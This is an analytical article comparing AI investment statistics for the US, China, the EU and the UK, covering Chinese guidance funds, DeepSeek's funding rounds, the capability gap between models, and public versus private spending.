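| Generative AI investment, 2025 (Quid) | $163.6 billion | $1.5 billion | 111 |
| Private AI investment, 2025 (Quid) | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion | 23 |
| The same, without three rounds by OpenAI and Anthropic | $217.9 billion | $12.4 billion | 18 |
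| AI venture capital, 2025 (Preqin) | $194 billion | $13.9 billion | 14 |
| Newly funded AI companies, 2025 (Quid) | 1,953 | 161 | 12 |
| Private AI investment, 2024 (Quid) | $109.9 billion | $9.4 billion | 12 |
| Private AI investment, 2013–2025 (Quid) | $757.3 billion | $131.8 billion | 5.7 |
| Private AI investment, 2013–2023 (Quid) | $361.5 billion | $110.0 billion | 3.3 |

The Quid figures come from Stanford HAI, though some were calculated by subtraction or from growth rates, and the Preqin figures come from the OECD. The two databases have nearly the same total for China, so the difference between the ratios of 23 and 14 comes almost entirely from the US total. The ratio also doubled in 2025, because US investment grew by 160% and China's by 32%.

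### How much Chinese state money is missing?

Quid's private investment figures are not designed to cover China's government guidance funds. These are state-run funds that buy shares in companies to earn a return and to support industries the government favors. Stanford HAI warns that private investment figures probably understate China's spending, and cites an estimate that the funds put $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023. That is more than all the private investment Quid recorded in China from 2013 to 2025.

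The estimate comes from Beraja, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI*. They calculated it in four steps:

1. They listed 1,863 government funds, mainly from two Chinese venture databases.
2. They used company registration records to follow each fund's shareholdings through up to four layers, because 73% of the money went to other funds first. This linked more than 90% of the money to companies that make goods or provide services.
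3. They labeled a company as AI if its registered business description contained one of their keywords.
4. They added up the investments in the 9,623 AI companies that had received government money.

The keywords make the estimate too high for a comparison with Quid. They include "automation", "robotics" and "big data" and match 1.4 million Chinese companies, so a maker of simple factory robots could count as an AI company. Beraja and colleagues also describe the $912 billion total for all industries both as the funds' capital, which can include money not yet invested, and as the amount the funds invested. On the other hand, the venture databases rely partly on self-reporting and favor successful, high-profile deals, so some investments are probably missing.

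Adding the $184 billion to Quid's total would also count some money twice. State funds often invest through private venture funds, and Quid may record the resulting rounds as private investment. According to Beraja and colleagues, companies with both government and private investors make up 52% of the government funds' AI portfolio.

The ratio of American to Chinese private AI investment for 2013–2023 is 3.3. Adding all the guidance-fund money to China's total, and federal AI contracts and grants to America's, lowers it to 1.3. If Quid had already counted half of the guidance-fund money, the ratio would be 1.9. Guidance funds therefore matter a lot for comparisons of the past decade, even if the estimate of their investment is far too high.

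Chinese government venture capital may have done less for advanced AI than the same amount of private investment. By the time they received funding, companies backed by private funds had produced three times as much software as those backed by government funds. The government-backed companies then grew faster, but from a lower base. SCCEI's *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*, a Stanford summary of the study, concludes that it is unclear whether the returns justify the investment. The Wire China's *Are Government Stakes the Key to AI Sovereignty* notes that critics point to corruption and waste in China's earlier state-backed chip funds, but argues that these critics overlook recent changes in how China manages innovation.

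The estimate stops in mid-2023, so it can't correct the ratio for 2025. *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), a White House paper by the Council of Economic Advisers, cites an estimate of $56 billion in Chinese public spending on AI in 2025. Adding this to China's private total would reduce the ratio from 23 to about 4.

But that correction is one-sided, because private investment figures also leave out what large American companies spend. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) puts major US technology companies' spending on AI infrastructure at about $420 billion in 2025. The headline of the press article behind the $56 billion estimate puts all AI investment in China that year at $98 billion. On these figures, American infrastructure spending alone was 4.3 times China's total. Adding US private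 investment raises the ratio to about 7, though this counts some money twice. A ratio between 4 and 7 is a rough estimate of the difference in spending, but a better one than 23.

### DeepSeek's missing investment

DeepSeek had no outside investors when it released the reasoning model that shocked financial markets in January 2025. The Next Web's *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure* reports that all of its funding had come from High-Flyer, a hedge fund founded by DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng. A venture database would have recorded no investment in one of China's most important AI developers.

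DeepSeek's first outside round, in mid-2026, raised about 50 billion yuan, or $7.4 billion. Caixin's *DeepSeek Reaches $52 Billion Valuation in Round Backed by Tencent, CATL* (2026) cites a regulatory filing by the luggage maker Anhui Korrun, whose subsidiary had invested through a private equity fund. DeepSeek's founder, Liang, personally contributed about 20 billion yuan, so outsiders provided only about $4.4 billion. The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time at a $50 billion valuation* reports that China's state-backed AI fund was the only outside investor to keep voting rights. A database that counts the whole round as private investment will therefore include state money and the founder's own money.

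In October, DeepSeek raised about $15 billion more, according to *China’s AI leader DeepSeek raises $15B* (Gonzalez, 2026). TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly raises $15 billion ahead of potential Shanghai IPO* (2026) reports that this was nearly double the original target. Together, the two rounds are 1.8 times all the private AI investment Quid recorded in China in 2025. If Quid counts them in full, its Chinese total for 2026 will probably jump. An analyst could mistake this jump for the start of serious Chinese investment in AI, even though DeepSeek had only changed its source of funding.

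### How far behind are Chinese models?

Chinese models are only months behind American ones. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found it about eight months behind the best public models. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* cites DeepSeek's estimate of three to six months and others of about seven. By July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 was about four months behind on Epoch AI's index.

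Investment figures would imply a larger gap. If training compute were proportional to private investment, and leading developers' compute grew fivefold a year, a country with 1/23 of the investment would be ln 23 / ln 5 = 1.9 years behind. At that growth rate, a lag of four to eight months corresponds to only a 1.7- to 2.9-fold difference in compute.

The trend in the investment ratio is also misleading. The ratio has risen from about 3 in 2021 to 23, while Chinese models have come closer to the frontier. The German broadcaster DW describes China as having gone from up to five years behind to just a few months behind.

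The small gap doesn't prove that money is unimportant, because Chinese developers can copy American methods. CAISI also compared only public models, and American companies have stronger ones that they haven't released. The Council on Foreign Relations suggests that the gap may be widening as US companies use AI to develop their next models. Much of the money raised in 2025 will pay for data centers that open in 2027 or later, so the investment ratio may be more informative about the gap in 2028 than about today's. US limits on chip exports to China will affect the 2028 gap too.

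### Public and private spending

The 2026 AI Index describes US public investment in AI as "modest". As evidence, Stanford HAI compares $20.4 billion in federal contracts and grants over 2013–2024 with $285.9 billion of private investment in 2025 alone. This sets twelve years of spending against one, but using the same years for both makes public spending look even smaller:

| Years compared | Federal AI spending | US private AI investment | Ratio |
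|---|---|---|---|
| 2013–2024 against 2025 | $20.4 billion | $285.9 billion | 14 |
| 2024 | $5.9 billion | $109.9 billion | 19 |
| 2013–2024 | $20.4 billion | $471.4 billion | 23 |

Stanford HAI's conclusion is right, but the comparison does not show how fast public spending was growing. Federal AI spending rose 2.4-fold between 2021 and 2024, while private AI investment worldwide rose by 4%.

A more serious problem is that federal and private money pay for different things. Grants make up 78% of the federal total, and most come from the National Science Foundation and the health department, which mainly fund research. Much private investment pays for things other than research.

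A fair comparison would cover the same year and the same activity, such as research. Federal AI grants came to about $5.1 billion in 2024. OpenAI alone spent about as much on research and training compute that year, around $5 billion by Epoch AI's estimate. This comparison is more useful to a legislator than a ratio of 14 or 19. A full comparison would add other companies' research and researchers' pay. It would also add classified contracts and AI work by government employees, which are missing from the federal data.

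International comparisons of public spending need the same care. Stanford HAI's figure of $3.7 billion for the European countries it tracks leaves out grants, because comparable data don't exist. Its US total includes grants and is more than five times as large. US contracts alone were worth $3.9 billion, or $4.6 billion with a more flexible type of agreement that federal agencies also use. Even the comparison of contracts is uncertain, because some European figures are the maximum value of a contract rather than the amount spent.

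China's guidance funds receive shares that they can later sell, whereas a US research grant gives the government no stake. Comparing $184 billion with $20.4 billion would therefore equate investments with grants.

### A White House ranking

The Council of Economic Advisers concludes that the United States ranks first on most AI measures, China second and the European Union third. Its investment chart for 2024 uses AI Index data and shows $109 billion for the United States and $9 billion for China, followed by the United Kingdom, Sweden and Canada.

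The United States' first place in private AI investment is secure. It also leads in Preqin's data and in the later edition of the AI Index. In Quid's figures for 2025, it would still have 11 times China's investment if every generative AI company, including OpenAI and Anthropic, were removed.

China's second place is much less certain, because the chart lists EU countries separately. The 2026 edition implies that Europe as a whole received about $19.5 billion in 2024. The previous edition put the United Kingdom at $4.5 billion, which leaves about $15 billion for the EU and a few smaller countries such as Switzerland, compared with China's $9.4 billion. Preqin also puts the EU slightly ahead of China for 2025, at $15.8 billion against $13.9 billion. From 2013 to 2024, however, China received about $119 billion and the EU roughly $50 billion, so China is second in accumulated investment but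 probably not in recent investment. The council's overall ranking also uses evidence on models and computing capacity.

Sweden fell from fourth place to 15th in the next edition, which covers 2025, with $0.97 billion. A few large deals in 2024 are a more likely explanation for such a sudden fall than a collapse in Swedish AI.

The paper also mixes incompatible figures. It gives US private investment in 2024 as $94 billion in one section and $109 billion in another, without explaining that the lower figure, from Our World in Data, is in 2021 dollars. It then presents the $94 billion as part of $252 billion in worldwide corporate investment, a total that includes takeovers, which implies a US share of 37%. The US share of private investment was about 72%, so this mistake makes the American lead look smaller than it is.

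A chapter of the April 2026 Economic Report of the President, the White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), reuses passages from the paper, so agreement between the two documents is not independent evidence.

### Is the EU level with the United Kingdom?

The OECD's data for 2025 show $15.8 billion of AI venture capital for the EU and $13.8 billion for the United Kingdom. In *Europe falls behind in the global race for AI venture capital*, Szczepanski (2026) concluded that the EU "weighs barely as much as the United Kingdom alone".

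The OECD points out that three deals worth $6.7 billion made up about half of the British total. Without them, the United Kingdom has $7.1 billion, less than half of the EU's figure. A fairer comparison would also remove the EU's three largest deals, but even if those also totalled $6.7 billion, the EU would still be 28% ahead.

The AI Index doesn't support the claim either. It reports $5.9 billion for the United Kingdom in 2025 and a combined $10.4 billion for France, Germany, Belgium and Sweden alone.

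British companies attracted between 2.5 and 3 times as much AI investment per person as EU companies, whether an analyst uses the AI Index or removes the three British deals from the OECD's data. This comparison uses populations of about 69 million for the United Kingdom and 450 million for the EU. An analyst can safely use this weaker claim to argue that the EU attracts little private AI funding for its size.

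### Record boom or recovery?

People who warn of an AI bubble often point to record investment. Stanford HAI says that more money went into AI in 2025 than ever before, and Quid's total was 2.4 times its 2021 level. In the OECD's data, AI venture capital rose only 0.5%, from $257.3 billion in 2021 to $258.7 billion in 2025, and fell after inflation. An analyst who compares 2025 with the 2021 peak would see a boom in Quid's data but only a recovery in the OECD's.

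Preqin recorded far more AI investment than Quid in 2021. Its figures also grew only 2.1-fold from 2023 to 2025, while the other providers' figures more than tripled.

The OECD's headline finding is that AI's share of all venture capital doubled from 30% in 2022 to 61% in 2025. In 2021, the share was about 32%, but AI companies received almost the same amount of money as in 2025. The share rose between 2021 and 2025 because venture capital for everything else fell by more than two thirds. Someone reading only the percentages might think investors had doubled their spending on AI.

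Estimates of AI's share of venture capital fall on both sides of half, so it is safe to say "about half" but not "well over half." Removing the five largest AI deals, worth nearly $63 billion, reduces the share to 54%. CB Insights puts AI's share at 48%, and Crunchbase puts it at about half.

Claims about generative AI are even less reliable. The OECD puts generative AI at 14% of AI venture capital in 2025, while Stanford HAI puts it at nearly half of private AI investment. The OECD's generative AI total of $35.3 billion is less than OpenAI's $40 billion round alone, so it can't include all the money raised by leading developers. A regulator who relied on that total would greatly underestimate how much money was at risk in a generative AI crash.

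The Congressional Research Service avoids these problems by relying on capital expenditure. Its figure of $420 billion for 2025 is well supported, since it is close to the Tom's Hardware figure. The Service also reports that some observers consider AI spending the largest technology-driven investment boom in history. The AI boom is larger than the railroad boom in dollars, but in 2025 it was still smaller relative to the economy. US railroad investment peaked at 2.6% of GDP in 1854, according to the Council of Economic Advisers, whereas $420 billion was about 1.4% of US GDP in 2025.
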